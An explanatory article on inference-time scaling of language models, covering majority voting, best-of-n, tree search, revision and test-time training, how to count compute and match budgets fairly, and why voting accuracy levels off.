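# How much accuracy inference-time scaling methods buy per unit of compute, and how fast that is improving

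## Five ways to spend more compute on an answer

Inference-time scaling means giving a language model more computation while it works on a question, in the hope of a better answer. The developer pays to train the model once, but inference, the computation that produces each answer, must be paid for on every question. The model uses the least computation when it writes one answer and stops. Writing twenty answers and taking a vote, or writing one and then correcting it, takes several times as much. Researchers have published many such schemes, but most are variants or mixtures of five methods.

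### Tokens, samples and reasoning models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. The sampling temperature sets how random the draw is. Near zero, the software takes the most likely token almost every time, and at higher settings it takes less likely ones more often. One model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Some of the methods below depend on that variety, because twenty identical samples take twenty times as much compute as one without improving the answer.

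A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word over a very large body of text. To turn it into a reasoning model, they usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, until it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) counts OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, as the first reasoning model. OpenAI's current guide for customers says a problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which customers cannot see but pay for as output.

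A base model is the trained model that an inference-time method starts from, before the method adds anything. It can perfectly well be a reasoning model. (Some writers keep the phrase for a model without any reasoning training, which is confusing but common.)

### The five methods on one problem

For example, a baker makes 7 trays of 12 rolls, drops 9 rolls, and packs the rest into bags of 5. How many bags does she fill? She has 84 rolls, then 75, so the answer is 15. Current models get this right, so the example uses a hypothetical, much weaker model that makes two kinds of mistakes. It sometimes calculates 7 × 12 as 74 and answers 13, and sometimes doesn't subtract the dropped rolls and answers 16.

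Majority voting, or self-consistency, takes several samples and returns the most common answer. If five samples are 15, 13, 15, 16 and 15, the vote returns 15. The method doesn't need a judge, but it does need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for a number and hard for an essay. It fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. For example, samples of 16, 15, 16, 13 and 16 give 16 even if the correct answer is 15. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) attributes the method to Wang and colleagues in 2023.

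Best-of-n also takes n samples, but a verifier, meaning a model or program that scores candidate answers, picks the one to return. If the samples are 16, 15, 16, 13 and 16 and the correct answer is 15, a good verifier picks the 15 that majority voting rejects. No verifier can pick a correct answer that was never sampled, so accuracy can't exceed coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that more samples raise coverage, but only a reliable selector turns coverage into accuracy.

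In tree search, the model writes several versions of the first step, a scorer rates them before any answer is complete, and the search continues only from the promising ones. On the baker's problem, one branch begins with 7 × 12 = 74 and another with 84. A process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of the working, should rate the 74 low, and then the search uses no tokens subtracting and dividing from a wrong number. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a potentially more efficient way to use a verifier than best-of-n. If the scorer rates the 84 low, however, the search prunes the only good branch.

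Sequential revision produces one answer, then tries to improve it in further passes that can see the earlier ones. For example, a first draft might calculate 74 rolls and answer 13 bags. On the second pass, the model might redo the multiplication, get 84 rolls, and correct the answer to 15 bags. Revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The result depends heavily on whether an external check, such as a calculator or a test suite, shows that the draft is wrong.

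Test-time training updates the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on the problem at hand before it answers. The other four methods leave the weights unchanged. The system might write a few problems like the baker's (6 trays of 15 buns, 4 of them burnt), train briefly on its own solutions, and then answer the original question. Or it might sample many answers to the baker's question and run a round of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the most common one. If the most common answer is the incorrect 16, this training reinforces the mistake. Niu and colleagues separate test-time training from the other methods because ordinary scaling typically leaves no lasting change in the model after it answers.

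The methods also differ in whether the extra work can run in parallel. Voting and best-of-n use independent samples, so generating twenty on twenty machines takes about as long as generating one. Revision is serial because each pass has to wait for the one before, and so is letting a reasoning model write a longer chain of thought. Tree search mixes the two, so *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) classifies it as a hybrid strategy. The survey's definition of test-time scaling excludes test-time training because the weights change. The distinction matters less to someone with a fixed amount of compute for a problem, since all five methods draw on it.

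### Reading an inference scaling curve

An inference scaling curve plots accuracy against the inference compute spent on each problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves at the UK AI Security Institute for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their construction is simple. For attempt *i*, take its final score *s* (on most of the benchmarks, 1 for solved and 0 for not) and the number of tokens *κ* it had used when it first reached that score. The attempt counts as zero up to *κ* tokens and as *s* from there on. The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is the average over all attempts:

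S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where the last factor is 1 if the attempt had got there within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. One feature of this set-up is easy to miss. A model could submit many answers within an attempt, and the attempt counted as solved if any of them was right. The curves are therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would see, and when McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

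The compute axis is almost always logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The practical reason is that compute budgets vary widely. Evaluators typically give a model 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but McFadyen and colleagues went up to 5 million. On a linear axis, everything up to 64,000 tokens would fall in the leftmost 1.3% of the chart.

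The price of this convenience is that the chart flatters the method. The philosopher Toby Ord made the case in an essay for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). On most charts with a logarithmic scale, the scale is on the vertical axis and a straight line means exponential growth. When the scale is on the compute axis, a straight line means

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(compute)

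so a tenfold increase in compute buys *b* percentage points, wherever you start. To gain *g* more points you multiply the compute by 10^(g/b). Say *b* is 10 and a dollar per problem gets 40%. Then 50% costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 70% costs $1,000. The line on the chart climbs steadily, and each equal step up costs ten times as much as the last one.

Ord calls exponential growth in compute the signature of brute force, and a direct comparison supports this. In 2024 Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right. Their curves also look roughly straight on a log-x chart between about 20% and 80%, though the full curves are S-shaped because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100%. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 also looked straight, but its compute axis had no numbers. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute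 force, but a straight line alone could not show whether it was.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts the arithmetic for everyday use but argues that there may be thresholds, so a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. That seems right to me as a point about value, but it doesn't change how to read the chart. Paying a thousand times more may be worthwhile for someone who wants one proof, but not for a company answering a million customer questions a day.

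The accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in compute depends heavily on the benchmark, so a claim that extra compute "works" means little without the name of the benchmark and the range of budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, in McFadyen and colleagues' runs on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, 78 times the usual budget added 11.9 points, or about 6 per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, 625 times the usual budget added 0.3 points.

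### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A score can go up because somebody spent more, because they used a better method, or because they started from a better base model.

Spending more compute on an answer moves you along a fixed curve of accuracy against compute. AI companies now offer this as a setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes five levels for its current models, from low to max. For Claude Fable 5.2, it advises customers to start at high, which already provides most of the gain, and warns that max costs more than the level below it, often for only a small improvement. On a reasoning model, any of the five methods has to beat raising the effort level, because the customer could always do that instead.

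In the simplest case, a better method shifts the curve left, meaning it reaches the same accuracy with a constant factor less compute. That factor is the compute multiplier. Snell and colleagues chose a strategy for each question according to its difficulty and beat best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute, a multiplier of roughly 4. Ord is unimpressed by shifts of this kind because they add little accuracy. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a multiplier of 4 adds 6, though the 75% cut in the bill may matter more to whoever is paying. A steeper slope or a higher plateau would impress Ord more. Ord's example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning in game-playing programs, which halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead and so doubles the slope. With a higher plateau, a method that used to level off at 40% might now level off at 80%, a gain that no amount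 of extra compute could have produced before.

A better base model shifts the curve too, often by more. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dated May 2025 to March 2026, under one protocol. On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, newer models solved a larger share of the tasks, counting a task as solved only if at least two of five attempts succeeded. On four of the benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, but token use did not change significantly on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models also levelled off earlier, while those for the later models mostly kept climbing. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often beats earlier models at the second-highest setting, but gives no figures.

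Announcements tend to report these gains as one number. In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* split one such number into two parts. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The first part, the shift, is how far the older model fell below the newer model's scaling curve at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from moving along the curve, with chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

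| Benchmark | Points from the shift | Points from longer chains of thought | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had looked at the same pair two months earlier and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Its result differs from Ord's partly because it converted the gains into equivalent amounts of pretraining compute. It also credited training with the whole gap between the old model and the new one with thinking mode off, although the new model still wrote two to three times as many tokens in that mode. Ord's split handles this better because it compares the models at the same output length. But this is only one pair of models, both now old, and the percentages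 should not be applied to current models.

The same confusion affects figures on falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. The algorithms category includes both better base models and better ways of using them. So the first question is how far and how fast better inference-time methods alone have shifted the curve.

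A shift also may not last when the base model improves. OpenAI's guide describes its reasoning models as weighing several approaches before they respond, which is some of what voting and revision were meant to add. If the base model always solves the baker's problem, all five methods use more compute without improving accuracy on it. Snell and colleagues got their multiplier of 4 from PaLM 2, a Google model they had fine-tuned to revise and check its answers because prompting alone did not produce useful revisions at the time. They also left out the compute spent on judging how hard each question was. We would need a new measurement to know whether anything like that factor holds for a 2026 reasoning model.

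## Choosing a unit of compute and matching budgets

Leaving out some of a method's compute, as Snell and colleagues did, makes its multiplier look too large and can even make a loss look like a gain. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), three copies of a small language model debated their answers to grade-school word problems. The debate scored 74.0% and a single sampled answer scored 70.1%, but the debate used 2,539 tokens per question and the single answer used 297. Majority voting with the same budget as the debate scored 79.2%, about 5 points higher than the debate (95% interval 0.7 to 10.0).

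The model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, was weak by current standards, but the same mistake is as easy to make with a strong model.

### What each unit leaves out

Most researchers count the tokens the model generates, which is easy to record and doesn't depend on the hardware or how busy the server was. But with a reasoning model, counting only the visible text leaves out the hidden reasoning, which is often most of the output. The provider's usage record gives the full count.

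Counting only generated tokens also leaves out the tokens a model reads, which favours methods in which the model rereads its own work. Mirzaei tested a version of best-of-8 in which the model read all eight solutions and picked one. The model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 under voting. Counting input tokens as well increased the method's deficit against voting on competition problems from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

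Input tokens are awkward to count, however. If the software draws twenty samples from one prompt of 2,000 tokens, the machine needs to process the prompt only once. With 500 tokens per answer, that makes 12,000 tokens in total, but 50,000 if you add the prompt to every sample. Wang, Jain and colleagues, in *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), count the shared prompt once in their price formula:

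cost = α₁ · (input tokens) + α₂ · (output tokens)

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token. Many providers also give a discount on cached input, meaning text they have kept from an earlier request. A revision method that resends a long conversation on every pass may therefore cost less than its token count suggests.

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token. Counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, puts large and small models on one scale. A common approximation is 2 operations per parameter for each token a model processes, and 6 for each token it trains on. But developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and counting operations leaves out the time the chip spends moving weights out of memory, which can be longer than the time it spends on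 arithmetic.

GPU-seconds, the number of chips multiplied by the time each is occupied, include that delay. They also depend on the chip, the serving software and how many requests share the machine, so two teams can get very different figures for the same method.

Customers care about dollars, and measuring in dollars allows comparisons between companies' models. But prices include the provider's margin and depend on any discount that applies that day. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) priced DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at its peak rate, and the off-peak rate is about half. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per attempt. In the paper's tests, GLM-5 cost $3.20 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20, but on 100 programming problems GLM-5 cost almost four times as much per attempt ($0.103 against $0.028)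 and solved 66 of them, against 93 for Opus.

### When waiting time is the budget

Waiting time is hard to reproduce because network delays and server load change from one run to the next, so *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoided it. Waiting time may still be the budget that matters to a user waiting for an answer, and measuring by it can change which of two methods ranks higher.

In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared serial and parallel scaling of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. For serial scaling, they forced the model to write longer chains of thought, from 1,024 tokens up to 8,192. For parallel scaling, they took a majority vote over answers of fixed length. To reach 83.3% accuracy, the single chain needed about 2,500 tokens and voting needed about 21,600, roughly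 nine times as many, but voting was 1.6 times faster.

Parallel answers produce tokens faster than a single chain because they share most of the memory traffic. To generate one token, the GPU has to load all the model's weights, about 64 gigabytes for a model of this size. A second answer generated at the same time uses the same weights and adds only about a quarter of a gigabyte of its own data at 1,024 tokens, so sixteen answers take barely longer than one. In these runs, the single chain produced tokens 16 times more slowly than the parallel answers, which more than cancelled its ninefold advantage in tokens.

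Going from 1 sample to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10 points and took almost no extra time, but going to 64 added only slightly more and began to slow the machine down. The result also depends on the base model. On the reasoning model QwQ-32B, serial scaling took 1.4 times as long as voting to reach the same accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, voting did better per token as well as per unit of time.

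Wang, Zhang and colleagues then added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. With 1,024-token answers, the combination raised accuracy from 75.0% to 82.3% and cut the time from 96 seconds to 57. Speculative decoding alone cut the time to 56 seconds and left accuracy unchanged, so the speedup came from the serving software and the accuracy gain from the extra samples. A researcher who applied speculative decoding to a new method but not to the baseline would wrongly credit the method with the speedup as well.

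All this applies to a machine with spare capacity, such as a workstation with one user. On a large server handling hundreds or thousands of requests at once, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues accept tokens as the budget in that case. A customer of such a server can still get parallel answers quickly, but pays for nine times the tokens.

Zhao, Lv and colleagues make the same point in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025), using the terms "compute-optimal" and "system-optimal". The setting that gives the most accuracy per token may not give the most per second or per GPU. They ran reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on MATH-500, using up to four GPUs, and calculated GPU-seconds per token as GPUs × waiting time ÷ tokens. Splitting the 14-billion-parameter model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each answer used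 about 2.4 times the GPU-seconds for the same tokens. The smallest model did worse on several GPUs than on one.

Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy flattens out as waiting time increases, and they contrast this with earlier work in which accuracy rose linearly with tokens. The difference probably comes from the scale of the axis rather than the hardware. A single chain of thought takes time roughly in proportion to its length, so accuracy should also flatten when plotted against tokens on a linear axis, and a logarithmic axis straightens the curve.

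Tokens on one base model, with input and output listed separately, are the best default unit for claims about a method, because readers can convert them into dollars at their own prices. Someone choosing a system for a particular job should instead compare systems within the money or waiting time the job allows.

### Counting every cost

Hariri, Chen and colleagues, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), treat the base model, prompt, voting or search procedure, verifier and stopping rule together as the system under test. They ask evaluators to declare a unit, total everything in that unit, and list separately whatever they cannot convert. Samples and verifier calls need separate counts because they can grow at different rates. For example, a selection rule that compares every pair of answers makes 120 comparisons for 16 answers and 4,950 for 100.

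A full count of compute for tree search includes abandoned branches and the scorer's calls on them. For revision, it includes critiques that changed nothing. Test-time training updates the model's weights for every problem, and a count of generated tokens leaves out that compute. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token and ordinary inference takes 2, so a training token uses about as much compute as three inference tokens.

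Methods should be compared by the compute they use, because some use much less than their limit. Yang and colleagues allowed each method one, two or four times the output tokens of a single attempt, counted every call against that limit, and published each method's actual cost. On 60 hard mathematics problems, a single attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.051. Under the fourfold limit, three attempts plus a judging step cost $0.176, or 3.5 times as much, and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 86.7%. A critique followed by a revision had the same limit but cost only $0.096, or 1.9 times as much, and reached 80.0%. Plotting both methods at "4×" would make revision look much worse value than it was.

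Training a verifier also uses compute, and the developer should spread this one-time amount over the questions the verifier will judge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), estimated the amount for an early verifier trained on 7,500 word problems with 100 solutions each. At about 200 tokens per solution, that is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the base model's pretraining tokens.

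Whether the compute used to train the verifier is negligible depends on how many questions follow. The system used about 40,000 tokens per question to write 100 solutions and have the verifier read them all. If each training token counts as three, training the verifier took the equivalent of about 600 million tokens, including those used to write the training solutions. Spread over a million questions, that adds 600 tokens per question, or 1.5%. Spread over the 1,319 questions in the benchmark's test set, it adds about 455,000 tokens per question, more than ten times the number used to answer it. Authors should report this one-time compute so readers can divide it by their own number of questions.

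None of these units includes human labour. Davidson and colleagues describe a later verifier whose training took only about 0.001% of pretraining compute but needed 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps, or about 1,100 hours of work at five seconds each.

### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Researchers tend to work harder on their own method than on the one they hope to beat. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tuning attempts for settings such as the prompt, temperature, number of samples and length limit. Researchers choose the settings on problems outside the test set, then run the test set once. Both methods should also run in the same harness, the software that gives the model its task and carries out its actions. Using the same harness matters a great deal on interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3.

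Chen and colleagues' tests of SETS show how the bias arises. SETS samples several answers, has the model check and correct each one, and then takes a vote. For each budget, the main charts plot the best result from all the settings tried, selected on the same benchmark being reported. For models that don't write long reasoning, Chen and colleagues tried up to 500 combinations of settings for SETS, 100 for voting, and 10 for a single chain of revisions.

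Reporting each method's best score on the test set favours methods with more settings to try, because some settings score well by luck. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 50%. On a benchmark of 60 problems, such as the AIME set that Chen and colleagues used, the best of the ten would score about 60% on average if their errors were independent. The bias is smaller in practice because the settings share the same problems and often the same samples, but it still favours the more adjustable method. SETS kept most of its advantage when settings were fixed in advance, scoring 68.5% on a trip-planning benchmark, compared with 60.6% for the best voting variant with a similar number of tokens.

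Yang and colleagues took more care, drawing 350 test tasks, leaving out any that a model had seen during development, and fixing the list before the first run. They also allowed the single attempt up to 131,072 tokens per problem and, in programming, let the model run its code on the public examples. Tighter limits on the single attempt would have left the other methods more room to improve on it.

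A length limit can favour some methods even when it applies to all of them. Mirzaei capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which cut off many long solutions to competition problems. On the smallest model, methods that wrote one solution lost at least a tenth of their answers this way, while methods that sampled several and voted lost well under 1%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-8 scored 2.4 points below voting with equal compute, but 2.7 points above it on the 109 of 150 questions that every method finished. Which method scored higher therefore depended on the cap, though neither figure is clearly the right one, because those 109 questions were the easier ones.

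### Comparing at the same cost

Wang, Jain and colleagues gave every method the same limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens and found that voting usually matched or beat more elaborate methods. Methods under the same limit can still use different amounts of compute. Mirzaei's procedure matches compute more exactly and needs only one batch of samples for the baseline.

1. Draw 16 answers to each question.
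2. To find what voting scores with N answers, pick N of the 16 at random, take the vote, and record the accuracy and the tokens. Repeat this 200 times and average. Doing so for several values of N gives the whole voting curve.
3. Run the new method and record the average number of tokens it really used, critiques and checks included.
4. Read the voting curve at exactly that cost, drawing a straight line between neighbouring points if necessary.
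5. Compare the two methods question by question, and resample the questions many times to get a confidence interval.

Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method was significantly better than voting in any of them. In ten, the method was significantly worse, although only two of those results survived a strict correction for making 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 or 6 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 3 points. Even the largest model was far smaller than those people now pay for, so the results may not hold for a 2026 reasoning model, although the same procedure can be used to test one.

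### Calculating a compute multiplier

Step 4 gives a difference in points. The compute multiplier is instead the compute the old method needs to match the new method's accuracy, divided by the compute the new method uses. In the debate example, voting scored 76.3% with 1,197 tokens, while debate scored 74.0% with 2,539, so debate's multiplier is below one half.

When the old method's curve stops short of the new accuracy, people extend it as a straight line on the log-x chart. A gain of *g* points is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(g/b), where *b* is the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. If *b* is 10, a 3-point gain is equivalent to 10^0.3, or about 2 times the compute. The estimate is sensitive to *b*, which is in the exponent and shrinks towards zero as the curve levels off. Mirzaei's voting curves provide measured slopes to use in this formula.

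| Voting curve | Accuracy | Points per tenfold compute | What 3 points are "worth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, competition problems, 1 to 16 samples | 55.7% to 69.3% | 11.3 | 1.8× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems, 1 to 16 samples | 90.1% to 93.4% | 2.7 | 12× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems, 8 to 16 samples | 93.2% to 93.4% | 0.7 | about 30,000× |

The second and third rows describe the same model on the same questions. In the third, voting gained only 0.2 points, so rounding the two percentages could by itself put the formula's result anywhere from 1,000 to a billion. The formula also assumes that accuracy from voting would keep rising with 30,000 times the samples. It almost certainly wouldn't, because once there are enough samples to settle which answer is most common, adding more doesn't change the winner.

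*ThinkRetrieve* (2026) shows a similar plateau for longer reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B scored 93.2% with about 5,500 tokens of thinking, peaked at 94.1% near 15,000, and then fell back. If a new method scored 97%, no amount of extra thinking would match it, so the multiplier would be undefined. In such cases it is better to report the change in error rate, which here would be a drop from about 6% to 3%.

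Some published multipliers are expressed in training compute rather than inference compute. Davidson and colleagues define "compute-equivalent gain" as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match an improvement made after pretraining. For example, 200 times more pretraining compute raised one benchmark score by 20 points, so they estimated that an 8-point gain from a better verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same method, which assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, gave one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting a gain of 6 on word problems and 1,200,000 on competition problems. Davidson and colleagues said that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

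Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line to allow for the plateau, and estimated the compute-equivalent gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 at about 9 on graduate-level science questions. It warned that very large gains can correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text. The measure also leaves out inference compute. The verifier trained on 7,500 word problems matched the gain from more than 26 times the training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

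### Errors to look for in a published comparison

A common mistake is to report coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, as if it were accuracy. Signs of this are labels such as "pass@k", "oracle" or "solved in any of k attempts", with no description of how a user would find the right attempt. Yang and colleagues took three candidate programs that each of five models had written for each of 100 programming problems, and compared ways of choosing among the three. Picking the program that passed the most public examples gave a correct one in 453 of 500 cases. Letting each model judge its own programs gave a correct one in 376. Coverage was therefore at least 90.6%, but a user relying on the model's judgment would have got 75.2% accuracy.

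Much of the judge's deficit came from cases where it failed to return a usable choice. Yang and colleagues recovered 61 correct submissions, with no extra compute, by using the first available program in those cases. This moved the method from 8.6 points below a single attempt to 3.6 points above it. If researchers don't report how they handle failed calls, their comparison may mostly measure the effect of that handling.

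Average costs can hide a few very expensive problems. If 99 problems cost 10 cents each and one costs $90, the average is about a dollar, far from the cost of any of them. A customer with a limit of $5 per problem would lose the expensive one, and might lose the reported accuracy gain as a result. It is a bad sign when a paper gives only the mean, without a median, a maximum or a hard limit. Another is a mean that varies widely between runs. In Chen and colleagues' repeated runs of 100-sample voting on trip planning, the average was 35,218 tokens per problem with a standard deviation of 21,558 between runs, compared with a standard deviation of 21 on MATH-500. A small share of extremely long answers would be enough to cause that much variation.

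Almost any method can look good or bad when it is tested at a single budget. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, two attempts with selection by public examples turned 31 failures into successes and no successes into failures. Three attempts with a judge, under a budget limit twice as large, turned 18 failures into successes but 61 successes into failures. Either result alone would give the wrong idea about parallel sampling in general. Plotting accuracy across a range of budgets shows where one method overtakes another.

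It also shows whether the baseline was running far into its plateau. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' SETS scored 89.3% with 25,392 tokens, while voting scored 87.8% with 47,026. A single chain of revisions also scored 87.8%, with 1,412 tokens. SETS therefore gained 1.5 points over voting with about half the compute, but needed 18 times the compute of the revision chain for the same gain.

Finally, it is worth checking that the method ran at all. Reflexion prompts the model to grade its own answer and retries only if the grade is "incorrect". Mirzaei found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model marked every answer as correct, so Reflexion never retried. It scored well for the compute it used because it had become a single chain of thought. The token count was a clue, since Reflexion used 323 tokens per question, barely more than the 297 for one ordinary answer.

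### Larger tasks need more tokens

Cost per problem can also rise because the problems have become bigger, which is easy to mistake for diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two by expressing cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does one-hour tasks for $5. If the next model does ten-hour tasks for $50, inference costs ten times as much per task but is still 5% of the human cost. Redwood Research doesn't count this as inference scaling, because a longer job takes more work for a person or a model. If the next model instead needs $500 for a ten-hour task, inference rises to 50% of the human cost, and part of the progress came from spending more per unit of work. That kind of progress can't continue for long, since another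 tenfold rise relative to the human cost would make the person cheaper.

In Redwood Research's account, each model's cost first grows in proportion to task length, as a person's does. Beyond some length, returns worsen, and a task twice as long might take eight times the compute. Better models keep cost proportional up to longer tasks. The post's author suspected, contrary to Ord, that most progress during 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad results. The post's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't settle the dispute. One reader suggested checking directly whether inference costs double faster than the length of task a model can do. If they do, models are moving closer to human cost.

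The distinction also affects how to read an inference scaling curve. If a tenfold budget adds only a few points on a benchmark of similar-sized problems, returns are diminishing. When a benchmark mixes ten-minute tasks with ten-hour ones, some of the extra budget goes to finishing the long tasks, which a uniform token limit cuts off first. Evaluators can set each task's limit in proportion to its human completion time, where that is known. Cost per task also changes with the token price and the number of attempts, so a rise in cost doesn't by itself show that a model is getting less out of its compute.

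## Majority voting and where it stops helping

In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, no method significantly beat majority voting, which needs no verifier or extra training. But its accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows, and on some problems more samples make the answer worse.

### The procedure and its settings

With N samples, majority voting returns

answer = argmaxₐ Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the answer from sample *i*. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need a majority. *CITE* (2026) notes that the most common answer can be well ahead of every rival and still have fewer votes than all of them together. If the right answer gets 40% of the samples and six wrong ones get 10% each, the right answer wins.

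*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range for sampling temperature. A higher temperature produces more mistakes and can also change which answer wins the vote, because it changes how often the model gives each answer.

The rule for matching answers also affects the result, because treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers splits the vote. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, compared whole numbers exactly and used a language model to decide whether two expressions or short phrases were equivalent. They gave no vote to samples without a readable answer, which were about 4% of samples in the worst case. The rule for breaking ties matters less. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that breaking them alphabetically instead of at random changed accuracy only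 in the third decimal place.

The last choice is when to stop, which could be after a fixed number of samples or as soon as one answer has a large enough lead in votes.

### Why voting levels off

As the number of sampled answers N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, by the law of large numbers. With enough samples, the vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most likely answer is correct. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) is named after this limit.

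How quickly majority voting settles on the most likely answer depends on the gap δ = p₁ − p₂ between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. After N samples, the chance that the second answer has at least as many votes as the first is at most e^(−Nδ²/2), so if the gap is half as large, it takes about four times as many samples to get the same bound. When the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, the most likely answer wins the vote about 95% of the time with 20 samples. When they are 0.32 and 0.30, it takes roughly 4,200 samples to reach the same rate.

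For example, a benchmark might have three groups of problems. On 40% of the problems, the model is right with probability 0.9. On another 30%, it is right with probability 0.5. On the last 30%, it is right with probability 0.2 and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. The table shows how many points each group adds to the score, assuming that all other wrong answers differ from each other and that the software breaks ties at random.

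| Group | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 36.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Right 50%, scattered errors | 15.0 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Right 20%, one common error | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| **Accuracy** | **57.0%** | **70.7%** | **71.4%** | **70.0%** |

In the long run, voting can't do better than 70%, because the most frequent answer is wrong on the third group. Accuracy peaks slightly higher, at about 73.4% with nine samples, when voting has fixed nearly all of the second group and still gets some of the third right by luck. Accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with N, contrary to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, so a score that peaks and then falls doesn't necessarily mean that the experiment went wrong.

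In the third group, at least one of 20 samples is correct 98.8% of the time, but majority voting picks the correct answer less than 5% of the time. A good verifier could recover most of that difference.

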